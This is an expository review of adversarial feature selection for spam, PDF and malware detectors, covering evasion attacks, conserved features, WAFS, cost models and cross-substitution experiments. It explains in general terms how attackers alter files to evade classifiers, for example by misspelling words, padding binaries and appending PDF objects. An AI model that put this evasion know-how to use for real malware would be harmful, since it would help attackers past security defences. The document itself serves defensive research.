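# Choosing Features That Attackers Cannot Easily Change: Adversarial Feature Selection and Conserved Features in Malware Detection

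## How detectors use features and how attackers change them

Adversarial feature selection means choosing what a machine-learning detector measures on the assumption that attackers will try to evade it. Such detectors filter spam, block malicious software (malware) and watch networks for intruders. They use features, which are measured properties of an input, such as the size of a file or the presence of a word, and learn from labelled examples which combinations of features go with harmful inputs. Attackers respond by changing those features. For example, a spammer can write "che4p" instead of "cheap" without making the word unreadable. Researchers have therefore looked for features that are harder to change. The strictest standard is the conserved feature, which an attacker cannot change by itself without breaking the malware. It is still unclear how far software can find such features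 automatically, and how well they work once attackers modify real files.

### From a file to a verdict

A detector first uses a feature mapping φ to turn an object z, such as a PDF file, into a feature vector x = φ(z), which is a list of n numbers. A scoring function h then turns the vector into a single number, which is higher for objects that resemble the malicious examples in the training data. The detector flags the object when h(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that part of the defence belongs in φ. Their reason is that malware analysts write φ, while h comes from a general-purpose learning algorithm with no built-in knowledge of programs.

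The detector released with *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the usual scale. Its feature mapping reads a Windows program without running it and produces 2,568 numbers. They cover the file's size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look), the entries in its headers, matches for 76 text patterns, details of its digital signature and 88 kinds of warning for files that do not parse properly. LightGBM, a program that fits a long series of small decision trees, learned the scoring function from 2.6 million files.

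A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. Lowering τ raises both, so neither means much without the other. The EMBER2024 detector catches 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that setting, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms on a machine with 100,000 harmless files. Joyce and colleagues point out that many uses require a rate below 0.1%. Papers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as τ varies. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use, so a detector can have an excellent AUC and still perform badly when few false positives are allowed.

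A detector's good results on ordinary test files are also weak evidence that it will catch evasive ones. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first. On these files, their detector's AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, and the area under its precision-recall curve, which is far more sensitive to false alarms, fell from 0.997 to 0.57. The second drop is partly due to testing only a few thousand malicious files against 303,000 benign ones. But with the same benign files and only 2,709 malicious files, from malware families new to the detector, the precision-recall area was 0.90, so the rarity of malicious files doesn't explain the whole drop.

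### Evasion and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious input after the detector has finished training, so that the detector calls it benign. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates this from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training stage itself. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, write evasion as a search for the cheapest change that works:

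minimise c(x′, x) subject to g(x′) < 0

Here x is the original feature vector, x′ is the altered one, and g is the score minus the threshold, so a negative value means "benign". The function c is the manipulation cost. For yes-or-no features, it is usually the number of features changed.

Suppose a spam filter adds 3 points for "cheap" and 2 for "pills", subtracts 2 for "meeting", and flags any email that scores 1 or more. An email containing "cheap" and "pills" scores 5, and no single word change gets it past the filter. Misspelling "cheap" lowers the score to 2 and adding "meeting" lowers it to 0, so evasion takes two changes. When features can take any value and the attacker minimizes squared distance from the original x, the exact solution for a linear detector g with weights w is x′ = x − g(x)·w/‖w‖². This moves x to the boundary by the shortest route and changes the most heavily weighted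 features most.

The attacker has to know g to solve this problem exactly. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge (a white-box attacker) knows all four. A black-box attacker knows almost none of this but may be able to submit files and see the verdicts. Many gray-box cases lie between the two. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks the proper test of the worst case.

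An attacker who knows only a detector's features can gather similar data, train a surrogate detector and design attacks against that. Zhang and colleagues simulate this with a surrogate trained on 500 emails and a real filter trained on 2,500. An email that barely passes the surrogate may well fail against the real filter, so their attacker makes the email look as legitimate as a fixed budget of changes allows, instead of stopping once it passes the surrogate. Even the "zero knowledge" attacker in the scheme of Pierazzi and colleagues has some idea of what kind of features the detector extracts. Defenders should therefore not rely on keeping the feature list secret, and should choose features that are hard to change even for an attacker who knows the list.

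### Changing numbers and changing files

The search above is a feature-space attack because it lets the attacker edit the numbers in x directly. A real attacker edits the file z and can change x only through φ, which is called a problem-space attack. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call such an attack realizable when the edited file keeps its malicious function.

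An attacker can't always edit a file to match a chosen feature vector. Take a PDF detector that records whether a file contains a certain harmless object and how large the file is in kilobytes. A 40-kilobyte malicious file without the object has the vector (0, 40). Suppose the detector's score is lowest at (1, 38). An attacker who could edit the vector directly would change it to those values. But inserting the object makes the file longer, so that edit alone cannot produce this vector. The attacker could shrink something else to make room, but the payload still has to run, and in a detector with thousands of features, that would probably change another feature as well.

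For software, φ usually has no inverse. Two different files can share one vector, and some vectors belong to no file. The obstacles to changing features vary by platform. On Android, where most detectors use yes-or-no features, *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding real code or a real permission, while changing it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. For Windows programs, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) groups 2,381 features into sets of about 50 correlated ones, because changing them one at a time could break their dependencies.

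Distance between feature vectors is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. As Tong and colleagues observe, an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which changes the file a great deal without harming the malware. Removing one JavaScript tag is a small change, but it may stop the malware from working. A feature-space model can therefore allow impossible files, and its limit on the amount of change can exclude files that a real attacker would use.

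Pierazzi and colleagues replace the cap with four conditions on the file itself:

- The attacker may use only the available transformations, for instance adding code but never removing any.
- The new file must preserve the semantics of the old one. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a suite of tests on which both versions must agree.
- The file must be plausible to a person who inspects it.
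- It must be robust to preprocessing, which means that cleaning steps such as deleting unreachable code leave it as it is.

An attack is then a sequence of transformations T that meets all four conditions and makes the score as benign as possible. Its effect on the features is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change that the attacker wanted and η holds the side-effect features, which are the features that moved only because the file had to satisfy the conditions. Say the attacker wants the detector to see a particular API call, a request that a program makes to the operating system. The call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, and those may register as features too. The side effects can help the attacker or hurt, and the same piece of code can produce different ones in two different programs. For software the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance and has to search.

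Side effects can also help the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of features that measure each byte value's share of a file's readable text. An attacker may find it hard to delete any of that text but can easily add more, which lowers the share of every byte value that the new text does not contain.

Two theorems in the paper by Pierazzi and colleagues relate feature-space attacks to problem-space attacks. The first states that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that the four conditions place on the features. In principle, no real file can fool a detector if no permitted change of the features does, but nobody can write those limits down exactly for programs. The second states that the attacker is sure to succeed if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker knows transformations that produce any permitted change of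 the features. Attackers come close to having this control over images, where they can set each pixel independently, but mostly lack it over programs. Careful choice of features is an attempt to reduce that control further, though it doesn't guarantee safety, because Pierazzi and colleagues showed on Android apps that an attack can succeed with far less control than the theorem requires.

### Choosing features for accuracy

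Designers can usually measure far more features than they need. Feature selection picks a subset, which saves computing time and can help the detector generalise when there are few training examples.

Filter methods rank features by a statistic, without training the detector. Information gain, for instance, measures how much a word reduces uncertainty about whether an email is spam. Zhang and colleagues used it to cut more than 20,000 words to 500 with no significant loss of accuracy. Filters are fast, but *Feature Selection via Probabilistic Outputs* (2012) points out that they rate a feature without regard to how the classifier will use it.

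Wrapper methods train a classifier on each candidate set of features and score the set by the classifier's results on data held back from training. There are usually too many subsets to try them all, so most wrappers use a greedy search. Forward selection starts with no features and, at each step, adds the one that improves the score most. Backward elimination starts with all the features and drops one at a time. Greedy search can still require a lot of training. Choosing 100 features out of 500 by forward selection means evaluating 500 + 499 + … + 401 = 45,050 candidate sets, with at least one round of training for each. The survey *Feature Selection* (2016) also lists embedded methods, which select features during training. Wrappers and embedded methods are usually more accurate than filters, according to *A Contrast Based Feature Selection Algorithm for High-dimensional Data set* (2024),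 but they need more computing and carry some risk of overfitting.

The standard versions of these methods all optimise accuracy, or a proxy for it, on data in which nobody is reacting to the detector. This can go wrong for two separate reasons.

A feature may predict well only because attackers have been careless. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF names an author. An attacker can fill in the field in seconds, but as long as few bother, it separates malicious files from benign ones well, and a selection method is likely to keep it. Similarly, Pierazzi and colleagues recount that an earlier attack showed the presence of font objects to be a critical feature for PDF detectors, although it had no real connection with malice and was easy to fake. The training data record how attackers behaved before the feature counted against them, which doesn't show how hard the feature is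 to change.

The other reason is redundancy. Suppose five words nearly always appear together in spam. One of them is enough for accuracy, so a good selection method will discard the other four, and the spammer then has to disguise only one word. If the filter kept all five and flagged any email containing at least three, the spammer would have to disguise three. Zhang and colleagues warn that a smaller dictionary may leave a spam filter just as accurate when there is no attack but make it considerably easier to evade.

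Small feature sets are not necessarily fragile. Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features that are hard for an attacker to change without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. They trained the same kinds of model on these 40 features and on the thousands of EMBER features, then ran eight automated attacks on 200 correctly detected malware files. They measured robustness as the share of files for which every attack failed.

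| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER features | Robustness, EMBER features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

Changing only the features took the nearest-neighbour model, which labels a file by the training files most similar to it, from complete failure to 93.5%. Every model also lost some accuracy. The attacks came from an off-the-shelf package and had sixty seconds each, so the table measures resistance to standard tools. Someone who had studied the 40 features might do better, and Gimenez and colleagues hold that an attacker can modify almost any feature of a program's file at least partly, if only by padding the file.

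### Two ways to respond

One response is to keep feature selection but change what it optimises. Zhang and colleagues score each candidate set θ by G(θ) + λS(θ), where G estimates accuracy, S estimates how many changes an attacker would need to evade a detector built on that set, and λ weights S against G. Their method is a wrapper because they knew of no way to estimate S without attacking a trained classifier.

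A defender can also keep all the features and use knowledge about attackers during training. In iterative retraining, the defender attacks the detector, adds the samples that evade it to the training data as malicious examples, then retrains and repeats. If those attacks take place in feature space, they may produce vectors that no working malware could have. Tong and colleagues add the constraint x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i, so the simulated attacker cannot change those features. The detector can still use everything else in the file, including evidence that an attacker could fake but often will not. The method depends on the conserved features having been identified correctly, whether by a person or a program.

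Gimenez and colleagues compared feature selection with retraining, although their retraining had no such constraint. They gave each defence the same 1,033 adversarial examples. For selection, they compared malware before and after attack and kept only the EMBER features that no attack had lowered. A random forest trained on those features reached an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the test attacks succeeded. A random forest trained on all the features, with the adversarial examples added to its data, reached 97.6% and stopped about 95% of the attacks. Selection was therefore slightly more robust, but its AUC was about two points lower. It also needed no expert to find the features. However, the attacks used to select the features came from the same package as the test attacks, and a new kind of attack could lower features that these did not.

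## Spam and PDF files: feature selection that scores resistance to evasion

Zhang and colleagues published wrapper-based adversarial feature selection (WAFS) in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2016. As in an ordinary wrapper method, the defender trains a classifier on each candidate set of features, but the defender also attacks that classifier and records how many changes the attack needed. WAFS can therefore select a feature that makes evasion harder, even if it adds little accuracy.

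### The score

Suppose d features are available and the detector may use m of them. A list θ of d ones and zeros describes the choice, with a 1 for each feature that the detector keeps. Zhang and colleagues look for the list that solves

maximise G(θ) + λS(θ) subject to θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_d = m

The first term, G, is the accuracy that a classifier trained on the kept features should reach when nobody is attacking it:

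G(θ) = E[u(y, g(x_θ))]

In this formula, x_θ is an input's feature vector with the discarded features deleted, and y is the true label, +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. As before, g is the classifier's score minus its threshold. The function u is 1 if g has the same sign as y, meaning the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all inputs the detector will receive. The defender doesn't know that average, so they estimate it by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, with a different part held out each time.

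The second term is the average cost of the cheapest successful evasion:

S(θ) = E[c(x*_θ, x_θ)], averaged over malicious inputs only

Here x*_θ is the closest altered version of x_θ that the classifier labels benign, and c is the manipulation cost. With yes-or-no features and a cost of 1 per change, S is the average number of features an attacker has to change. In the toy spam filter from the previous section, an email with both "cheap" and "pills" takes two changes to disguise, and an email with only "cheap" takes one. If those were the only two spam emails, S would be 1.5.

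S would be a poor target by itself, because a classifier that flagged every email would be impossible to evade. Only G prevents such a classifier from getting the best score.

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up to make the attacker need one more change. Suppose feature set A gives an accuracy of 0.98 and takes 2 changes to evade, while set B gives 0.96 and takes 6. Their scores are 0.98 + 2λ and 0.96 + 6λ. B scores higher when 4λ is greater than 0.02, so when λ is greater than 0.005, which means the defender values each extra change at more than half a percentage point of accuracy. At λ = 0.001 the scores are 0.982 for A and 0.966 for B, and at λ = 0.01 they are 1.00 and 1.02.

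In practice, Zhang and colleagues divide λ by the largest S among the candidates they are comparing, because S tends to depend on the number of features in the set. In the example, they would divide by 6, so B would need a λ above 0.03. The values in their experiments are far higher, at 0.5 for spam and 0.9 for PDF files. At λ = 0.5, a candidate whose S is 2% below the largest must be more than one percentage point more accurate to beat the candidate with the largest S. However, the candidates at any one step differ by a single feature, so their S values may be close, which would limit the effect of a high λ. To choose λ for spam, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and allowed the detection rate without an attack to fall by at most 1%.

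### Adding or removing one feature at a time

Forward selection starts with an empty set and repeats the following steps until it holds m features:

1. For each feature k outside the current set, form a candidate set by adding k.
2. Train classifiers on that candidate set by cross-validation, and estimate its accuracy G_k.
3. Attack the same classifiers, and estimate the evasion cost S_k.
4. Divide λ by the largest S_k to get λ′.
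5. Add the feature with the highest G_k + λ′S_k permanently.

Backward elimination uses the same score, and drops the feature whose absence leaves it highest.

The S term can rescue redundant words that an ordinary wrapper would discard, because they give the spammer more to disguise.

Greedy forward selection cannot measure robustness well in its first steps. Evading a classifier with one yes-or-no feature takes at most one change, and a spam email that the classifier already misses needs none, so S is just the share of spam that the classifier catches. S does not separate robust sets from fragile ones until several features are in, and by then the early choices are permanent. Backward elimination avoids this problem but has to train its first classifiers on every feature.

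### Finding the cheapest evasion

All of this requires finding x* for many inputs, where x* is the version of an input that evades detection with the least modification. How hard this is depends on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues used support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible margin on either side.

A linear SVM gives each feature a fixed weight. If the features are yes-or-no and every change is equally hard to make, the attacker can evade detection with the fewest possible changes by starting with the one that lowers the score most, then the next best, until the score falls below the threshold.

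An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel has a curved boundary. It scores an input by its similarity to the training examples:

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each xᵢ is a training example with label yᵢ, the weights αᵢ and the constant b come from training, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. No formula gives the nearest point on the other side of such a boundary, so the search proceeds in small steps. While the classifier still labels the altered input malicious, the search moves it in the direction that lowers g fastest. Once the classifier labels it benign, the search moves it back towards the original. If a step breaks another rule, such as a feature's permitted range, the search returns the input to the nearest permitted value. The search stops when the distance from the original no longer shrinks noticeably or after a fixed number of steps.

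This search can fail where g is flat, because no direction looks better than any other. With an RBF kernel, that happens far from all the training examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the search twice, once from the malicious input and once from the nearest benign example, and keep the result that changes the malicious input less. For word counts and yes-or-no features, which can't change by fractions, they use the slope of g to pick a few promising features, try changing each one, and keep the best change.

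The search can still miss the smallest change that evades the classifier, so it can overestimate how much an attacker must change but never underestimate it. A feature set may therefore earn a high S because its boundary is hard for this particular search to handle, even though an attacker with a better search could evade the classifier with a smaller change.

The search also needs a classifier whose score changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees. That is a serious gap for malware detection, where tree ensembles such as the EMBER2024 detector are common. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues describe constructing adversarial examples for tree ensembles as computationally challenging. They have since worked on speeding up the attack when it must be run repeatedly, as a wrapper would require.

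### The computing bill

With five-fold cross-validation, testing the 45,050 candidate sets needed to choose 100 features out of 500 requires training 225,250 classifiers, before any tuning of the SVM's own settings. The training sets in the spam experiment held 2,500 emails, about half of them spam, so attacking each spam email once per candidate set would take roughly 56 million evasion searches. Zhang and colleagues reply that feature selection usually happens offline, so the extra running time may not matter much. That is reasonable for 500 words but less convincing for the thousands of features in a modern malware detector, particularly one that its owners retrain often.

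Zhang and colleagues also tested weight evenness, a measure that earlier researchers had proposed for linear classifiers and that can be computed without simulating an attack. It is 0 if one feature carries all the weight and 1 if every feature carries the same amount. The intuition is that with even weights, no single change has much effect. But across 200 linear classifiers, each trained on 200 examples, weight evenness had almost no correlation with S. They suggest this is because the measure ignores the data. Evenly spread weights help little if most of them belong to words that spam seldom contains.

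### Results on spam and PDF files

The two experiments were set up to differ in most respects:

| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails | 5,591 benign and 5,993 malicious files |
| Features | 500 words, each present or absent | 114 keywords, each counted up to 100 |
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with an RBF kernel |
| Search | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
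| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Training and test sets | 2,500 emails each, five repeats | 500 files each, ten repeats |
| Permitted attack | Misspell or insert up to 20 words | Add up to 50 keywords |

For both spam and PDF files, Zhang and colleagues compared WAFS with the same wrapper method selecting features for accuracy alone. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 1% and measured the share of malicious inputs it still caught as they allowed the attacker more changes. They tested one attacker who knew the classifier completely and another who knew only the selected features and the type of classifier, and so had to develop attacks against a surrogate classifier.

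The spam experiments compared sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without an attack, WAFS and ordinary selection showed no statistically significant difference, although ordinary selection occasionally did slightly better. When the attacker could change words, WAFS caught significantly more spam in every comparison, against both attackers. Its detection rate still fell as the attacker changed more words, but more slowly than with ordinary selection. With 20 word changes, even the attacker with a surrogate could get past the WAFS filter almost every time.

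The evidence from PDF files was weaker. A PDF consists of linked objects, and each feature is the number of times a keyword for a type of object occurs. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets an editor append new versions of a document. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the attacker only raise counts, so x ≤ x′ for every feature. They tested sets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords. Under attack, WAFS did better on average than ordinary selection, and it was not significantly less accurate without an attack. But the results varied a lot between repeats, and only a few of the differences were statistically significant against the attacker with full knowledge. Against the attacker with a surrogate, WAFS was significantly better for the three smaller sets once the attacker could add more than about three keywords. The variation may come from the small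 training sets and the curved boundary.

In the PDF experiment, WAFS mostly kept keywords that are more frequent in malicious files than in benign ones. This makes sense because the rules let the attacker add copies of a keyword but not delete them, so the attacker could raise a malicious file's keyword count to match benign files but could not lower it. Nobody programmed this preference into the search, but people had supplied the fact behind it, that adding objects is easy and removing them is hard.

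Zhang and colleagues note that a defender who knows that fact could prefer features with low values in benign files, without training or attacking any classifier. For malware, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, raise the similar possibility of removing only the features that indicate benign behaviour. An attacker gains little against such a detector by adding harmless-looking material, but the detector also loses whatever those features contributed to avoiding false alarms.

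### What the score assumes

S is only as accurate as the cost function c, and both experiments assigned the same cost to every permitted change of the same size. In the earlier invented example, suppose the spammer can defeat set A by deleting the link to the shop and the product's name, and set B with six misspellings. If each deletion costs as much as five misspellings and there is no lower-cost way to evade either set, A costs 10 to evade and B costs 6. A is then both more accurate and harder to evade, so WAFS would choose it at any positive λ. With equal costs, WAFS would have chosen B for any λ above 0.005, making the filter less accurate and easier to evade.

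The form of the cost function also matters, even when all features are equally hard to change. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes, suits an attacker who would rather change a few features a lot, while the squared distance (from the ℓ2 norm) suits one who would rather change many features slightly. Zhang and colleagues chose the ℓ1 norm, which for words is simply the number of words changed. *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* argues that spammers may prefer to alter only a few features because their message has to keep working, and that the best defence against such attacks is an ℓ1 regulariser, a training penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. The resulting detector relies on fewer features, whereas WAFS can keep redundant ones so that the attacker has to change more.

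WAFS also assumes that the attacker changes features one by one. This is fairly accurate for words in an email, but a spammer with a script that respells every suspicious word needs almost no extra effort for the sixth misspelling, and deleting one sentence can remove several watched words at once. In those cases S overstates the attacker's effort. It can also understate it, if changing one feature of a program forces the attacker to repair several others. A spammer may also swap a watched word for an unwatched one that serves the same purpose, a problem that *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* examines for spam and malware detection.

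The experiments couldn't have exposed any of these errors, because the test attackers had the same costs and permitted changes as the attacker simulated during selection. The attacks also changed only feature vectors, so no one checked whether a rewritten email still worked as an advertisement or whether an altered PDF still ran its payload. For the PDF files, the rule against removing keywords makes the altered vectors more believable, but it doesn't ensure that each one corresponds to a working file.

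Zhang and colleagues recognise that it is hard to turn a vector back into a real object. They propose starting from a list of edits that people can actually make, such as those in existing tools for disguising malware, and letting the simulated attacker use only these. Every evasion found that way corresponds to a real file. However, the search may miss evasions outside the list that need smaller changes, so S would again be too high.

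### Comparing feature sets of different sizes

The defender must fix m before running WAFS, which has no rule for choosing it. Bao and colleagues argue that comparing a raw count of changes, such as S, across feature sets of different sizes is unfair to small detectors, because changing 2 features out of 10 alters a far larger share of the input than changing 2 out of 500. They therefore divide the smallest successful change by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features and p identifies the norm. For the ℓ1 norm, this is the change divided by f.

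Detectors with few features do well by Bao and colleagues' measure. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an ℓ1 penalty that they strengthened to leave fewer features, and attacked it with full knowledge of the detector. One dataset held 828 ransomware samples and 942 benign programs, with 232 features that recorded how often each program made particular API calls. Cutting these to 10 made the detector about 3.5 times as robust on their combined scale and lowered accuracy by about 6%. Keeping 50 doubled robustness and lowered accuracy very slightly. On a version of the PDF data that Zhang and colleagues had used, cutting 114 keywords to 10 raised robustness by about 70% and lowered accuracy by 0.3%.

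Whether to divide by the number of features depends on what limits the attacker. Two changes among 10 features come to 20%, and six among 100 come to 6%. By the relative measure, the smaller detector is more than three times as robust, even though evading it takes a third as many edits. A spammer limited by the number of edits has no reason to care about the percentage. The percentage would matter if the defender also ran a second detector to look for unusual inputs. Bao and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since altered inputs in their tests stood out more sharply from genuine ones as the number of features fell. The raw count is therefore the better guide to the attacker's effort, and the percentage is the better guide to how conspicuous the attack is. The choice of measure doesn't affect which features WAFS picks for a given m, because all the candidates at one step are the same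 size and dividing every S by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Ordinary feature selection doesn't always make a detector more fragile. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, applied four standard methods to five kinds of classifier, on a dataset with 16 classes and more than 260 features. One of their attacks added the same number to every feature of every test sample, using the most damaging of 1,000 candidates. All four methods reduced the accuracy that SVMs lost under this attack, compared with no feature reduction. Permutation importance, which ranks each feature by how much shuffling its values between samples lowers accuracy, was the most effective. For decision trees, recursive feature elimination, a wrapper that repeatedly drops the least important feature, increased the loss.

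That attack shifts every feature at once by the same amount, so it has little in common with a spammer choosing which words to change. The measure also favors classifiers that had less accuracy to lose. Still, the experiment shows that feature selection can make one classifier more robust and another less robust, which is a reason to test the particular classifier in use, as a wrapper does.

### Faster and randomised versions

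Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation or to get more protection from the same score. Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, tried to reduce the computation. They added robustness under attack to mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), a well-known filter that selects features that are informative about the label and overlap little with each other. Because their method is a filter, it doesn't depend on any particular classifier. On spam and PDF data, with an attacker who had full knowledge, they found that it ran faster than WAFS and performed better under attack, with comparable accuracy. This is surprising because mRMR penalises redundancy, and redundant features are what force an attacker to make extra changes. The added robustness criterion has to outweigh that penalty. Wu returned to the subject with two colleagues in Huang, Wu and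 Li (2023), *Research on filter-based adversarial feature selection against evasion attacks*.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) uses the same computationally intensive score, but to build many classifiers instead of one. Forward selection produces a series of nested feature sets, starting with the best feature, then the best two, then the best three. The method trains an SVM on each set. For every verdict, it picks a few of these classifiers at random and takes a majority vote. The experiments used three at a time, from sets that held more than half of the features. The random draw is meant to stop an attacker from working out where the decision boundary lies.

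On PDF files, this ensemble took nearly twice as many feature changes to evade as a single ordinary SVM or an ensemble trained on random subsets of features. In the same experiments, a single SVM with WAFS features also clearly beat both alternatives, which supports the original PDF result where its evidence was weak. For spam, the new ensemble's advantage was less certain. When the attacker knew all the classifiers and followed their average slope, it did about as well as the ensemble with random subsets.

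Counting changed features doesn't capture one drawback of random voting. An attacker who can submit the same file repeatedly gets a new draw of classifiers each time, so a file that fools some of them may eventually get a favourable set of three. Training also remains slow, especially when the initial number of features is large, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* names this as its main limitation.

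A newer method selects features without simulating attacks. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, start with a trained classifier and give each feature two scores. To score importance, they shuffle the feature's values and measure the fall in accuracy as a share of the total over all features. To score robustness, they add a little random noise to the feature, measure the resulting disturbance as a share of the total, and subtract that share from 1. The feature's resilience is the sum of the two scores. They use rankings based on these scores to build a collection of feature sets, train a classifier on each with noisy copies of the data, and let a random third of the classifiers decide each case.

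The sum depends only on the difference between a feature's share of the damage from shuffling and its share of the damage from noise. A feature that accounts for 30% of each scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, and a feature that accounts for 5% of each also scores 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. The ranking therefore favors features that matter when shuffled but hardly matter when a little noise is added. That may be reasonable for continuous measurements, but it is unclear what a little noise would mean for yes-or-no features. The scores also contain no information about what an attacker can change or how hard the change would be, which S was designed to capture.

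In the test by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time against a plain SVM and 32.5% of the time against the full method. The full method also raised accuracy without an attack from 94.2% to 96.5%. Removing feature selection did the most harm, raising the attack's success rate to 51.5%, compared with 35.6% without the random choice of classifiers and 36.8% without the noisy copies. But the data were 600 artificial points with ten numerical features, labelled by their distance from zero. The points did not represent real emails or programs, so an attack could not break anything by changing their features. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method on real data and against other robust designs.

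A defender can also build attack information in advance into a score that is quick to compute, as in the selection experiment by Gimenez and colleagues, which needed no new attack for each candidate feature set. *DWFS-Obfuscation* (2025) does something similar for sorting Android malware into families. It favours important features that stay stable when the code is obfuscated (disguised without changing what it does). For network traffic, *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) rates each feature by how easily an attacker could alter it, and gives the destination address the safest rating. Such ratings are quick to use, but a defender first has to get them from a source such as an expert's knowledge of the system or a collection of past attacks.

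## Spam and Android apps: when using fewer features makes evasion easier

WAFS compares feature sets of the same size, so it doesn't show whether shrinking the set was wise. If a filter watches for only a short list of words, a spammer can use words that aren't on it. Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik studied this tactic in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, published in 2014. Cross-substitution means using one feature in place of another to achieve much the same end. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", swap two letters to turn "clearance" into "claerance", or type a zero for the letter "o". Similarly, in Unix scripts, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector that has learned to look only for "cp" will miss the other command.

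### An example with two synonyms

Suppose a spam filter adds 3 points for "money" and 2 for "cash", and flags any email that scores 2 or more. In the training data, spam that contains "cash" nearly always contains "money" too, and only 2% of spam has "cash" without "money". An email offering "free money" scores 3. If the spammer changes the offer to "free cash", the email scores 2 and the filter still flags it.

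Now suppose the designer drops "cash" to shorten the list. This lowers the detection rate on the old spam by at most two percentage points. But "free cash" now scores 0, so the spammer can get past the filter with one edit that doesn't change the offer.

Counting changed features does not reveal this difference. The spammer can evade the filter by deleting "money", whether the filter watches both words or only that one. S, the number of changes needed to evade the filter, is 1 for this email either way, so WAFS gains almost nothing by keeping "cash". S increases when the filter watches redundant words that appear together in the same email, but it increases little when the filter watches a word that the spammer has not used yet.

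A better cost model has to recognise that deleting "money" spoils the offer and replacing it does not. Earlier models added up the changes, each multiplied by aᵢ, the importance of feature i to the attacker:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here x is the email the spammer would ideally send and x′ is the altered version. Li and Vorobeychik give each feature i an equivalence class Fᵢ, which contains the feature itself and everything that can stand in for it. The cost becomes

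c(x′, x) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

where j runs over the members of Fᵢ whose values have changed. If there are none, feature i adds nothing. When "cash" replaces "money", the old value for "money" (1) matches the new value for "cash" (1), and the old value for "cash" (0) matches the new value for "money" (0). The swap is therefore free. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs the full amount for that word.

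*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) gives an attack algorithm in which substitution within a class also carries no penalty. The attacker can then evade the one-word filter without penalty, while the lowest-penalty way to evade the two-word filter is to delete "money".

### How many words a filter needs

To see how much this matters in practice, Li and Vorobeychik trained filters on different numbers of features and then attacked them. Their simulated attacker looks for the cheapest altered version that the filter accepts. If even that version exceeds a fixed cost budget, the attacker gives up and sends the original. They used three collections:

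| | Enron emails | Ling-spam emails | Internet advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test inputs | 3,172 and 2,000 | 1,158 and 289 | 476 and 119 |
| Class balance | Equal | Five legitimate emails per spam email | Four advertisements per other item |
| Features available | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Features kept | 5 to 1,000 | 5 to 500 | 5 to 200 |

They ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes and kept the highest-ranked ones. A ranking like this would drop "cash" in the example, since few spammers had needed the word. They then trained naive Bayes, linear SVM, RBF-kernel SVM and neural network classifiers.

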